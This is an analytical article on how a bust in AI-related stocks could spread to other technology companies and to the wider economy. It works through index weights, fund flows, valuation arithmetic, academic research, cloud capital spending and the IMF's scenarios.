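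Technology reached its peak weight faster in 2000. MSCI found that the weight of technology and communications nearly doubled within 20 months, or about one percentage point a month, and then halved over a similar period. The recent rise took more than a decade, with a dip in 2022. From March 2025 to the autumn of 2026 the weight grew by about half a point a month, but unevenly. Information technology rose from 32.4% of the S&P 500 at the end of February 2026, by Schwab's figures, to 40.6% three months later, much faster than the average pace of the dot-com boom.

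The dot-com boom also relied more on a few winners than the AI boom had by early 2025. Technology shares produced 74% of the US market's gains in the two years before the 2000 peak and 56% in the two years to February 2025. The ten biggest contributors produced 67% and 53% of the gains, respectively. Later gains were probably narrower, since AI-related companies accounted for around 80% of the US market's rise in roughly the first nine months of 2025, according to The Irish Times.

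The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the S&P 500's fall in the dot-com crash came directly from technology and telecommunications shares. Those shares lost about 70% between the start of 2000 and the end of 2002. If they made up 35% to 40% of the index at the start, they accounted for 25 to 28 percentage points of its 38% fall, and the remaining companies together lost only about 17% to 21%. At today's weight of nearly 50%, the same fall in the two sectors would take about 35 points off the index even if no other share moved.

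A high weight makes any bust more visible in the index and means that owners of ordinary index funds would bear more of the loss, but it does not make a bust more likely. In the autumn of 2026, a saver with an S&P 500 fund had about half their money in technology and communications companies, whether or not they wanted to bet on AI.

### When investors sell the index itself

A fall in AI companies' shares lowers the index arithmetically without changing the price of any other company. Withdrawals from index funds can lower those other prices too, because the funds hold every member of an index in proportion to its weight. If an investor loses faith in AI and takes $1,000 out of an S&P 500 fund, at early December's weights the fund sells about $51 of Nvidia and $84 of Apple, but also about $649 of shares outside technology, including banks, drugmakers and supermarkets.

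Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade on the stock exchange, add a step. Heavy selling of an ETF pushes its share price slightly below the value of the shares it holds. Trading firms then buy the ETF's shares, swap them with the fund's manager for the underlying shares, and sell those, so every company in the index still faces some selling.

A fall in Nvidia's price does not by itself make an ordinary index fund sell shares, because Nvidia's weight shrinks at the same rate in the fund and in the index. Leveraged funds, which use borrowed money or contracts with a similar effect, do have to sell after a fall. Ordinary funds spread the fall to other companies only if investors withdraw money, and the companies affected depend on which funds investors leave. A chip fund that has to repay investors sells only chip shares, while a technology-sector fund also sells Apple, Salesforce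 and Accenture. Technology-sector funds are therefore the most direct route from doubts about AI to other technology shares.

S&P Dow Jones Indices counted $71 billion of trading in May 2026 in funds and futures contracts linked to its technology sector, more than for any other sector. Because this total includes all trading, it is a sign of how easily investors could get out, not of how many did.

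New share listings can have a similar effect. When SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, funds that track the index had to sell some of their other holdings to buy it. According to Der Stieg, some analysts suggested that investors also sold technology shares in November to buy shares in the AI company Anthropic when it listed.

### How much index-fund flows move prices

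*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), by Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. Their explanation is that many large investors, such as funds that must keep a fixed percentage of their money in shares, cannot buy much more when others sell. This challenges economists' long-held assumption that when investors sell a sound company's shares for reasons unrelated to its business, the sales hardly matter because others will see a bargain and buy until the price recovers.

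If the estimate also holds for withdrawals, taking out 1% of the stock market's value would push prices down by about 5%. Other shares would then fall 20% only if investors withdrew about 4% of the market's value, which is a large sum. The estimate covers money that leaves shares altogether. An investor who moves from a technology fund to an equal-weighted fund keeps the money in shares and supports the prices of other companies.

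The $5 figure is hard to confirm because investors usually sell for a reason. If they withdraw money after bad economic news, prices would have fallen anyway. Gabaix and Koijen tried to get around this by removing the buying and selling that all groups of investors had in common, then studying the unusual trades that remained in particular groups. The method works only if those trades were unrelated to news about company profits, and nobody can fully check that.

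*The Disappearing Index Effect*, by Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, reports evidence that points the other way. When a company joins the S&P 500, index funds have to buy its shares whatever the price. As a result, the shares of newly added companies gained about 7% more than the market in the 1990s. In the 2010s they gained less than 1% more, even though index funds had become much bigger. Other investors had apparently learned to supply the shares that the funds needed. But these results concern individual companies. An investor can easily replace one large company with a similar one, whereas nothing closely replaces the stock market as a whole. Both findings could therefore be right, and the $5 estimate is more relevant if investors sell shares in general.

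An AI bust could spread to unrelated technology companies if belonging to the same index makes shares move together. Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Jeffrey Wurgler found in *Comovement* (2005) that a company's shares moved more closely with the S&P 500 after joining it, although its business had not changed. Honghui Chen, Vijay Singal and Robert Whitelaw disputed this in *Comovement Revisited* (2016). Shares have usually risen sharply before they join the index, and shares that have done so tend to become more sensitive to the market anyway. When Chen, Singal and Whitelaw compared new members with companies whose shares had risen similarly, almost all of the extra movement with the index disappeared.

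Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni and Rabih Moussawi found in *Do ETFs Increase Volatility?* (2018) that stocks with higher ETF ownership had larger daily price swings. Part of those swings later reversed, as one would expect if trading in the funds had pushed prices away from what the companies were worth. This evidence suggests that index selling could add to a healthy software company's fall for days or weeks, but would not explain a loss lasting years.

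Equal selling need not cause equal price falls, either. Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng argued in *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* that money flowing into index funds raises the prices of the largest companies most, because betting against a giant company requires a large and risky position, so few investors correct its price. They studied inflows, but if the effect also works in reverse, withdrawals would lower the share prices of the largest AI companies more than those of the smaller software firms that funds sell along with them. MSCI noted in 2025 that many of the leading technology shares trade less, relative to their size, than the leaders of 2000 did, which could make their prices swing more if investors turned against them.

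## How lower valuations spread to other technology stocks

Selling by index funds can push a healthy company's shares down for days or weeks. For the shares to stay down longer, investors must either expect lower profits or demand a higher yearly return to hold them. Doubts about profits can be limited to AI companies, but a higher demanded return can lower the price of any share, even if the company's business has not changed.

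### Lower profits and higher required returns

In symbols, the simplest valuation formula contains both causes:

P = D / (r − g)

P is the share price, D next year's payout to shareholders, r the return investors demand (the discount rate) and g the expected yearly growth of payouts.

If the discount rate is 7%, a company growing at 4% is worth 33.3 times next year's payout, and one growing at 1% is worth 16.7 times. If the rate rises to 8%, the faster grower's multiple drops to 25, a loss of 25%, and the slower grower's drops to 14.3, a loss of 14%. The faster grower loses more because a higher discount rate reduces the value of distant payouts most, and about three quarters of its value comes from payouts more than ten years away, compared with 56% for the slower grower.

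If r stays at 7% but investors lower their growth forecast for AI companies from 4% to 3%, AI shares again lose 25%, but other shares don't move. The table also includes a case in which r rises and the growth forecast falls.

| Company | Only AI growth falls, to 3% | Only the required return rises, to 8% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company growing at 4% | −25% | −25% | −40% |
| Software company growing at 4% | 0% | −25% | −25% |
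| Slow grower, at 1% | 0% | −14% | −14% |

The size of the fall in AI shares therefore reveals little about how far the trouble will spread.

The example assumes that investors demand the higher return forever. If they demanded 8% for three years and then went back to 7%, the fast and slow growers would each lose just under 3% of their value, so a brief one-point rise in the required return does little damage to either.

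The required return also has two parts, the interest rate on safe bonds and an extra reward for taking risk, and they can move in opposite directions. In 2022 rising interest rates drove technology shares down even though investors hadn't lost faith in AI. An AI bust would probably lower rates, since the Federal Reserve tends to cut them when the economy weakens. If investors wanted an extra percentage point for risk but interest rates fell by half a point, the fast grower would lose 14% instead of 25%, and the slow grower 8% instead of 14%.

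### What drove the falls of 2000 and 2007

Nobody can observe expected profits or required returns directly, so economists have to infer them. Campbell, Giglio and Polk (2012), in *Hard Times*, did this for the US stock market as a whole. They relied on a near-identity: if share prices fall and the outlook for payouts has not changed, people who buy at the lower price will earn more later. In symbols,

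surprise in today's return = news about future payouts − news about future returns.

They used quarterly data from 1929 to 2010 on five things: the market's return above that of Treasury bills, share prices relative to companies' average profits over the past ten years, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, the gap in valuation between cheap and expensive small companies, and the extra interest that riskier companies pay on their bonds. They estimated how each quarter's values predict the next quarter's. For each surprise, they added up the changes it made to forecast returns in all later quarters. That sum is the news about future returns, and they counted any part of the market's unexpected return that it couldn't explain as news about payouts.

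The simplest version of the calculation uses only returns and the price-to-profit ratio. If prices unexpectedly fall 10% while past profits are unchanged, more than nine points of the fall count as the effect of higher required returns, and less than one point as the effect of lower expected profits.

The S&P 500 fell 39% between March 2000 and September 2002, mainly because required returns rose. It fell 44% between September 2007 and March 2009, mainly because expected profits dropped. Campbell and colleagues sorted 12 boom-and-bust episodes since 1929 by cause. Only three, with peaks in 1929, 1937 and 2007, began mainly with bad news about profits. Three others, in 1946, 1961 and 1987, came almost entirely from changes in required returns, and no recession followed within the next few years. In the remaining six, including the dot-com crash, required returns rose first and profits weakened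 several quarters later, usually with a recession 9 to 18 months after the initial shock. If an AI bust followed this common pattern, other technology shares could fall well before their companies reported weaker profits.

The split is only as reliable as the return forecasts behind it, which explained just 3% to 4% of the variation in quarterly returns. Campbell and colleagues tried to improve the forecasts by requiring the estimates to fit a theory of why some shares earn more than others, but a statistical test rejected the combined model at the 1% level. The versions of the model agree about the dot-com crash but disagree about the autumn of 2008, so the dot-com result is more dependable. Campbell and colleagues also note that profits kept rising for three quarters after the peak in 2000, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because their profit measure is a ten-year average, which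 can keep rising while current profits fall.

Most sectors outside technology rose in 2000, which is odd if investors demanded a higher return from every share after March. The likely explanation is that the study measures one required return for the whole market, weighted by company size. Investors may have accepted unusually low returns on technology shares during the boom and gone back to demanding normal ones afterwards, which would raise the market's average even if they demanded no more from a food company or a bank. Campbell and colleagues allow for something similar, listing sales by overoptimistic traders to more cautious investors as one reason for a rise in required returns.

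Their estimates support the idea that fast-growing companies are the most exposed. Since 1963, growth shares have reacted noticeably more than value shares to changes in the market's required return. Value shares reacted more before 1963, so the pattern doesn't always hold. The post-1963 pattern suggests that, among other technology companies, a rise in the required return would hurt young software firms priced for distant growth more than mature IT-service companies.

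### How a technology's risk becomes everyone's risk

An AI boom might raise the return that investors demand. While a new technology is small, investors can avoid most of its risk by diversifying, so they need little extra return to hold its shares. Once most businesses depend on the technology, a disappointment would hurt the whole economy, and investors could not avoid that risk by diversifying.

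Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model of this change. It has a large old sector and a tiny new one that uses a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would add to productivity if everyone used it. The starting estimate is zero, with a standard deviation of four percentage points a year. People learn by watching the new sector, and at a fixed date they decide whether to convert the whole economy, which they cannot undo. They do so if the expected gain, ψ, is large enough:

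ψ ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

κ is the cost of converting as a share of capital, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is roughly the number of years over which the gain will build up. With the paper's main settings, the threshold is about four percentage points a year, most of which compensates for risk rather than the cost of converting.

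The effect on share prices is large. While the technology stays small, uncertainty raises the value of new-sector companies, because compounding makes the possible gains bigger than the possible losses. After adoption the same uncertainty lowers their value, because it now threatens everyone's wealth. For two new-sector companies with the same expected profits, one in an economy that has just adopted the technology and one in an economy that has just rejected it, the ratio of the two prices is

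price with adoption / price without = e^(−γA²σ²).

With γ at 4, A at about 18 and σ at about 0.035, the company in the adopting economy is worth roughly 80% less.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated the model 50,000 times, and about 2% of the runs ended in adoption. In those runs the new sector's shares rose on good news about productivity and then fell as the required return climbed. The old sector's shares also lost value relative to its capital, but more gradually. The new sector's beta to the old one rose from 0.75 to 1.5 in the second half of the process. So in the model both sectors' shares fall, but technology shares fall much further.

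The internet years look similar. Pástor and Veronesi treated the Nasdaq as the new sector and shares on the New York and American stock exchanges as the old one. The Nasdaq's beta relative to the older exchanges rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Its annual volatility rose from 11% in 1995 to 47% at the start of 2002, while that of the older exchanges rose from 8% to 21%. They found a comparable pattern in American railroad shares, which fell more than other shares up to 1857 as the railroads spread west of the Mississippi. These similarities are weak evidence of the cause, however, because the recession and the accounting frauds of 2001 and 2002 could also have made the Nasdaq and other shares fall together, which would raise the measured beta.

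Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, make a stronger objection. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which people may adopt the technology whenever they like, and reported similar results. But they showed only prices relative to capital. Gutierrez and Ready reran the model and found that with free timing the share prices themselves rise steadily and never crash. They derived an approximation that explains why:

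log(price) ≈ log(price if adopted now) + (expected wait until adoption / time left) × γA²σ²

A crash happens only if a small piece of good news suddenly makes the expected wait for adoption much shorter. This can happen when there is a single decision date, because a slightly better estimate shortly before that date can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption. If adoption can happen at any time, each piece of good news brings it only a little closer, and the better profit outlook outweighs the extra risk. Gutierrez and Ready found no crash in any of the 16 combinations of settings they tried, although they could produce one with extreme assumptions.

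Gutierrez and Ready also found that when the dot-com bubble burst, the profitability of the most expensive Nasdaq companies fell along with their share prices. If adoption risk had burst the bubble, prices should have fallen while technology companies' profitability was still improving. For companies held by the five largest AI funds, prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, even though about 70% of firms were already using AI. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that growing adoption is unlikely to burst an AI bubble. Their data end well before the sell-off of autumn 2026.

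This objection concerns what could start a bust. The model is more useful for judging how far one would spread, because the technology's risk becomes market-wide with or without a fixed date. Before adoption, bad news about the technology helps the old sector by making a costly and risky conversion less likely. The same news lowers expected profits everywhere once the technology has been adopted. The effect of an AI disappointment on other companies therefore depends on how far they have already rebuilt their business around AI. The 70% figure does not show how far they have, because a firm that uses a chatbot can easily drop it.

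### When investors price shares by category

A software company's shares could also fall because investors group it with AI companies. In *Comovement*, Barberis and colleagues describe investors who simplify their choices by sorting shares into categories, such as "old economy" and "new economy", and then move money between the categories. Each share's return then has two parts:

return = the company's own news + change in sentiment about its category

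If investors sour on technology as a category, that pulls down the shares of every company with the label, whatever its own news. Traders could profit by buying the underpriced shares, but they may lose money before prices recover, so the correction takes time.

They tested this idea on 455 companies that joined the S&P 500 between 1976 and 2000, comparing each share's beta to the index in the year before it joined and the year after. Measured on daily returns, beta rose by 0.15 on average. It rose by 0.07 for companies that joined before 1988 and by 0.21 for later ones, which fits the growing popularity of index investing. When they also controlled for the return on shares outside the index, beta to the index rose by 0.33 after a company joined, and beta to the outside shares fell by 0.32.

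The effect is weaker over longer periods. On monthly returns the simple beta rose by only 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. Barberis and colleagues also recognized that some of the daily effect arises because shares in the index react to news faster than others do. Chen and colleagues, whose comparison with similar rising shares removed almost all of the effect, also criticized the equation with two indices, because its estimates can shift for reasons unrelated to joining the S&P 500. The two indices move so closely together that it is hard to separate their effects. *Additions to Market Indices and the Comovement of Stock Returns* (2011), an International Monetary Fund study, found that beta rose after companies joined the main index in most of 40 markets, and attributed much of the rise to investors grouping shares into categories. Together, the index studies support at most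 a modest and short-lived effect.

Companies that switched to internet-style names during the dot-com boom saw their shares gain about 74% more than would otherwise have been expected over the ten days around the announcement, according to *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001). The gain was similar whether a company did much or little internet business, and it did not fade in the period after the announcement. That would be hard to explain if investors had been judging each company's profits. But the name changes took place in the late 1990s, when internet shares were soaring, so the lasting gain does not show how the label affected these companies once the boom ended.

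Similarly, in April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI computing company, although it had no experience in the field. Its shares rose about 600% that afternoon, according to *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (Wahba, 2026). A commentator quoted in The Star's *Myseum takes flight after Allbirds in fresh AI rebrand wave* (2026) put the gain in market value at $127 million in one session, more than twice the $50 million that the company planned to raise for AI chips. Allbirds was changing its business as well as its label, so the case is less clear-cut than a simple renaming. It was also tiny by then, and small investors buying together can move the share price of a tiny company far more easily than that of a large software company.

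### The case for shared prospects

Technology shares may move together because the companies' fortunes are linked. Many sell to the same corporate customers, compete for the same engineers and benefit when businesses spend more on computing. If an AI bust made customers cut their technology budgets, a fall in software shares would be a sensible response to lower expected profits, even if investors did not treat technology stocks as a single group. Barberis and colleagues used additions to the S&P 500 as a test because joining the index does not change a company's business. There is no such clean test for the technology label, because it reflects the business a company is in.

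Shared prospects do not always fully explain why shares move together. Barberis and colleagues cite earlier research on Royal Dutch and Shell, whose shares were claims on the same stream of profits. Their prices should therefore have moved in step, but often did not. Other research found that the prices of funds holding foreign shares moved as much with the market where the funds traded as with the market where their assets were. These examples show that who trades a share can affect its price, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be in a fall that also has real causes.

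How long a loss lasts partly indicates why investors sold. If they sold a software company's shares only because of its label, the shares should recover as its profits hold up. If they sold because its customers were cutting back, the loss should last, and the cutbacks should eventually show up in the company's sales. A recovery doesn't prove that the label was the cause, because shares that fell when investors required a higher return would also tend to earn more afterwards.

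Investors may also group technology stocks differently than they did in 2000. Early in 2026, software shares fell because investors feared that AI would succeed, so at least some investors saw AI as a threat to software. Being grouped with AI companies as technology stocks would then hurt software shares less in an AI bust than the dot-com comparison suggests. It would still hurt them if people who own both through the same technology fund sell the fund.

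## How spending cuts would reach other technology companies

An AI bust could lower a software company's share price without reducing its sales. It would directly reduce sales at other companies, because one company's capital spending, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, is another company's revenue. Suppliers of AI data centers would lose sales first. The spending cuts would affect most software, device and service companies later, and mainly if they slowed the whole economy.

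### How much the large cloud companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their full-year spending plans have grown since January.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
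| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 630 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft lowered its figure in October because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity, a sign of scarce supply rather than weak demand.

Some totals are higher. The BBC put the 2026 commitments of the same four companies plus Oracle at $800.6 billion, as quoted in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). The data company FactSet estimated almost $800 billion in July, but included finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Even these totals may leave out some projects that the companies only partly own. Meta, for example, is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion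 cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent once they open.

Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on computing infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, and 35% into data centers. If the other three companies split their spending the same way, roughly $475 billion of this year's total would go to makers of chips, memory, servers and network gear, and $255 billion to builders and to makers of power and cooling equipment. Both figures overstate AI spending, since some of the total is unrelated to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, about $28 billion was outside its cloud arm. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic add to demand mostly by renting computers, so much of their money reaches hardware makers through the cloud companies.

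The suppliers' dependence is easiest to see in countries that specialize in the hardware. In the first quarter of 2026, growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand exceeded the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell slightly short, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

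Suppliers' shares could fall even if spending does not. Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend much more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. If the four instead repeated this year's $730 billion or so, their suppliers would receive 27% less than Fitzgerald expects. Investors who had priced in the trillion would probably value the suppliers' shares lower.

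### From lost orders to lost profits

When AI data centers buy less, a supplier's profit usually falls by a larger percentage than its sales, because only some of its costs fall too. Variable costs, such as parts, fall with output, but fixed costs, such as factories and research staff, stay the same for a while.

| | Before | AI orders fall 30% | AI orders fall 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI data centers | 50 | 35 | 20 |
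| Other revenue | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Variable costs | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Fixed costs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 30 | 21 | 12 |

When AI orders fall 30%, total sales drop 15% and profit drops 30%. More generally,

change in profit = AI share of revenue × change in AI orders × (revenue − variable costs) / profit,

with every figure on the right taken from before the fall. Here that is 0.5 × (−30%) × 60/30, or −30%. A company with the same costs that earned only a tenth of its revenue from AI data centers would lose 6% of its profit, and one that earned nothing from them would lose nothing. This is the strongest reason to expect a bust to stay contained at first, since most software and IT-service companies sell little or nothing to the builders of data centers.

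The table assumes that the supplier's prices hold, which is optimistic. If it had to cut all its prices by 10% and sold as much as before, its revenue would be 90, its costs would still be 70, and its profit would fall by a third, which is worse than losing 30% of its AI orders. Makers of memory chips are especially exposed to price cuts because one company's chips are a close substitute for another's, and customers who buy memory for phones and laptops pay the lower price too.

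Losses also tend to grow further down the supply chain. Suppose a server maker keeps a quarter's worth of parts in stock and its quarterly sales fall from 100 to 85. It needs only 85 in stock, so it uses up the surplus 15 and orders 70 that quarter. A 15% fall in its sales becomes a 30% fall in its orders from parts suppliers. The makers of chip-manufacturing machines face even more risk. Suppose a chip company with 100 machines buys 30 a year, 10 to replace old ones and 20 to keep up with growth. If its sales stop growing, it buys only 10, a drop of two thirds, even though it sells as many chips as before.

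Suppliers can limit the damage by cutting their fixed costs within a year or two. If customers are waiting for deliveries, as Microsoft was in October, cancelled orders would shorten the queue before they reduced sales. Long contracts also delay the damage, although a customer in trouble may renegotiate them.

Suppliers could lose orders even if the technology works. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that tougher competition could lower the profit margins investors expect from AI, reducing investment and causing an abrupt market correction, even if AI raised productivity as much as hoped. Such a bust would hurt the companies that build AI more than those that use it.

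### What the buyers would save

The same cut can raise the free cash flow of the companies that make it. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital spending. A cloud company that brings in 100 and spends 90 on data centers has 10 left. If it cuts that spending by 30%, to 63, it has 37 left. Even if weaker demand for AI also reduced the cash coming in to 85, it would have 22 left, more than twice what it had before.

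A 30% cut to this year's spending would save about $219 billion, more than three times the four companies' combined free cash flow over the 12 months to September. That cash flow was $62 billion, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, though a European fine and a build-up of inventory were partly responsible in Alphabet's case. Microsoft's cash flow beat forecasts, while some of its rivals turned more to outside investors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). Companies that rely on outside money to keep building would face pressure to cut spending as soon as investors became reluctant to provide it.

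When a company cuts its spending on servers, its cash flow can recover much sooner than its profit, because it deducts the cost of each server from profit over the server's useful life, which is generally six years at Alphabet. A company that bought servers for 30, 60 and 90 in three successive years would deduct 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 in the third year. If it cut its purchases by 30%, to 63, in the fourth year, its deduction would still rise to 40.5, compared with 45 if it had bought another 90. So a cloud company whose AI sales disappointed could report falling profits for years after it stopped expanding, and its shares might not rise as much as investors would expect from its cash flow.

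The large cloud companies have also already committed much of their planned spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. The purchase commitments alone are more than four times its capital spending for the year, though they also cover things like inventory and energy. Such commitments protect suppliers for a time and limit how quickly the buyers could cut spending.

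### The investment slump after 2000

The closest precedent is the fall in spending on computers and networks after the dot-com boom. Telephone companies and internet start-ups had bought far more equipment than their customers needed. When investors stopped financing them, they stopped ordering, and many went bankrupt.

Makers of network equipment were hurt most. Cisco had ordered parts expecting the boom to continue, and in 2001 it wrote off a large stock of them. It made only about 14 cents of profit for each dollar of sales, so a 14% drop in sales would have wiped out its profit if it could not cut any costs. Nortel and Lucent relied more heavily on telephone companies and never recovered. By then, companies outside technology had also cut their budgets, so software and computer makers lost sales too.

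In January 2026 the IMF found that investment in information technology was at its highest share of US output since 2001 and broadly similar to its share in the dot-com years, though it had risen more gradually and had sped up only in 2025. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects US spending on data centers and related infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, 凤凰网 reported. That would average about 3.6% of US output a year, a bigger effort than building the railroads, the electricity grid or the internet. The estimate assumes that the boom continues. In a bust, much of that money would never be spent, and suppliers that had expanded to meet demand would be left with idle factories.

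The companies buying technology equipment are much stronger financially than the buyers of 2000. Many of those were young companies with no profits, while today's largest buyers have huge businesses in advertising, software and shopping. They are unlikely to go bankrupt and could keep building data centers through a period of doubt about AI. But there are very few of them, and if two or three cut spending in the same quarter, suppliers would have no other customers of that size to replace them.

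A fall in American AI spending would also do less damage to the American economy than its size suggests, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. The IMF said in April that US technology spending grew strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but imports offset its effect on output. If companies cut AI investment by an amount equal to 1% of US output, and half of that money had been going to imports, US output would fall by only about 0.5% at first. The rest of the loss would fall on countries such as South Korea and Taiwan. Shareholders do not get the same protection, because although Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, the profit on them belongs to the owners of a US-listed company.

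### When shareholders spend less

A stock market fall can also slow the economy by making households poorer. Economists call this the wealth effect. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, pointed out in GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* that AI affects US growth through both investment and the value of people's shares.

Economists usually put the effect at a few cents of spending a year for each dollar of stock wealth. The effect is hard to measure because when people expect good times, share prices tend to rise and people spend more anyway. Comparing places where residents own many shares with places where they own few removes part of this problem, since both face the same national economy.

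At three cents per dollar lost, a $10 trillion loss would cut yearly spending by about $300 billion, or roughly 1% of US output. The cut would be $200 billion at two cents and $500 billion at five. A loss of that size is plausible. It is about 14% of the value of the US stock market, and the S&P 500 would lose a similar share of its value if technology shares fell 40% and all others stayed flat.

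The market has become so large that any given percentage fall now matters more than it did in the dot-com crash. In January the IMF put the value of US shares at 226% of yearly output, up from 132% in 2001. The fall in spending, as a share of output, is

cents spent per dollar of wealth × percentage fall in shares × (market value / output).

If spending falls by three cents for each dollar of lost share value, a 20% fall in shares would reduce spending by 0.03 × 0.20 × 2.26, or about 1.4% of output, compared with 0.8% in 2001. Foreigners own some of those shares, and a larger part than a decade ago, so American spending would fall by less. If they own a fifth of the market, the loss would be 1.1% of output. The IMF noted that foreign owners would cut their own spending, which would spread the slowdown to other countries. S&P Global (2025) considers the wealth effect relatively important for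 American households, whose spending makes up almost 20% of the world economy.

These estimates probably overstate what would happen in the first year. Households adjust their spending slowly, so a fall that returned chip shares to their price of a year earlier would take away wealth that few people had begun to spend. Share ownership is also concentrated among rich households, which can keep spending out of other savings. However, the estimates leave out the further drop in spending that would follow if restaurants and shops lost customers and laid off staff.

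### How a recession would shrink technology budgets

Technology companies with no AI sales would lose revenue as their customers cut spending. A business whose sales are falling puts off replacing laptops, cancels consulting projects and hires fewer people. Much business software is priced per user, so a customer with fewer employees needs fewer subscriptions.

Spending cuts would hit technology companies at different times. IT-service companies would lose sales early because clients can postpone projects within weeks. Software companies with yearly contracts would lose sales more slowly, as the contracts came up for renewal. Apple's sales would depend on how many people kept their old phones for another year.

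Software companies' profits are also sensitive to small changes in sales because most of their costs are fixed. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, variable costs of 20, fixed costs of 60 and a profit of 20. If a recession cuts its sales by 5%, revenue falls to 95 and variable costs to 19, so profit falls 20%, to 16. If investors thought the loss was permanent and valued each dollar of profit as before, the shares would also fall 20%, enough for a bear market. A company could avoid most of the lost profit by cutting staff, and investors who expected a quick recovery would look past one bad year. Still, a fairly ordinary recession could spread a fall in AI shares to the whole technology sector, even if nobody sold software shares because of their connection with AI.

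The recession could then reduce AI spending further. Advertising, a large source of Alphabet's and Meta's cash, is one of the first things many companies cut in a downturn. With less money coming in, both companies would find it harder to pay for data centers, and suppliers that survived the first round of cuts would face a second.

This sequence could take a year or more, as it did in most of the busts that Campbell and colleagues studied. Share prices could fall sooner, since investors try to anticipate recessions.

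### The IMF's scenarios

In a scenario the IMF published in October 2025, a moderate correction in AI shares, combined with costlier and scarcer credit, cut global growth by 0.4 percentage points compared with its main forecast. The IMF added that losses could be larger if technology investment fell more sharply or shares dropped further, and that the United States and Asia would bear most of them.

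A year later the IMF looked at a harsher scenario, in which AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than investors had hoped. Investors lose faith, US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. This would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. The IMF also drew up a scenario in which AI raises productivity with little inflation, and one in which suppliers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. It did not say which was most likely.

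The two scenarios assume different shocks, so the difference between their figures doesn't mean that the danger tripled in a year. The IMF's main forecast in October 2026 already assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, so the 1.3-point loss would come on top of that. The IMF forecast world growth of 3.4% for 2027. If growth in 2028 would otherwise have been the same, the bust would reduce it to about 2.1%, a severe slowdown but not a collapse in world output.

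Neither scenario shows what would happen to software or device companies. A world slowdown of 0.4 points might barely reduce their sales, and their share prices would then depend mainly on whether investors demanded a higher return. A slowdown of 1.3 points, concentrated in countries where US technology companies make much of their money, would probably shrink their customers' budgets noticeably.

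### What could soften the blow

The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and tends to support share prices. The IMF argued in January that a rapid fall in demand after an AI bust would call for rapid rate cuts.

Inflation could make the Fed slower to act. The IMF does not expect US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% until mid-2028 (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). War in the Middle East had kept oil above $100 a barrel (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). In the same week, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, urged central banks to keep policy tight where inflation persists (Xinhua, *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom*, 2026).

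A bust would itself reduce inflation, however. Households would spend less, and data centers would stop competing with other users for electricity, memory chips and construction workers. So the Fed would probably cut interest rates eventually. But it might wait for proof that inflation was falling, and in the meantime other technology companies would lose sales and pay high interest on their debts.

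The Fed also has less room to cut interest rates than it had in 2001, when it lowered its main rate by more than four percentage points. In April 2026 the IMF expected that rate to fall to about 3.1% by the end of 2027. Cuts as large as those of 2001 would take a rate of 3% or 4% below zero. Long-term borrowing costs might not fall with the Fed's rate, because they also depend on how much the government borrows. IMF official Athanasios Vamvakidis named rising bond yields as a risk alongside an AI-related correction.

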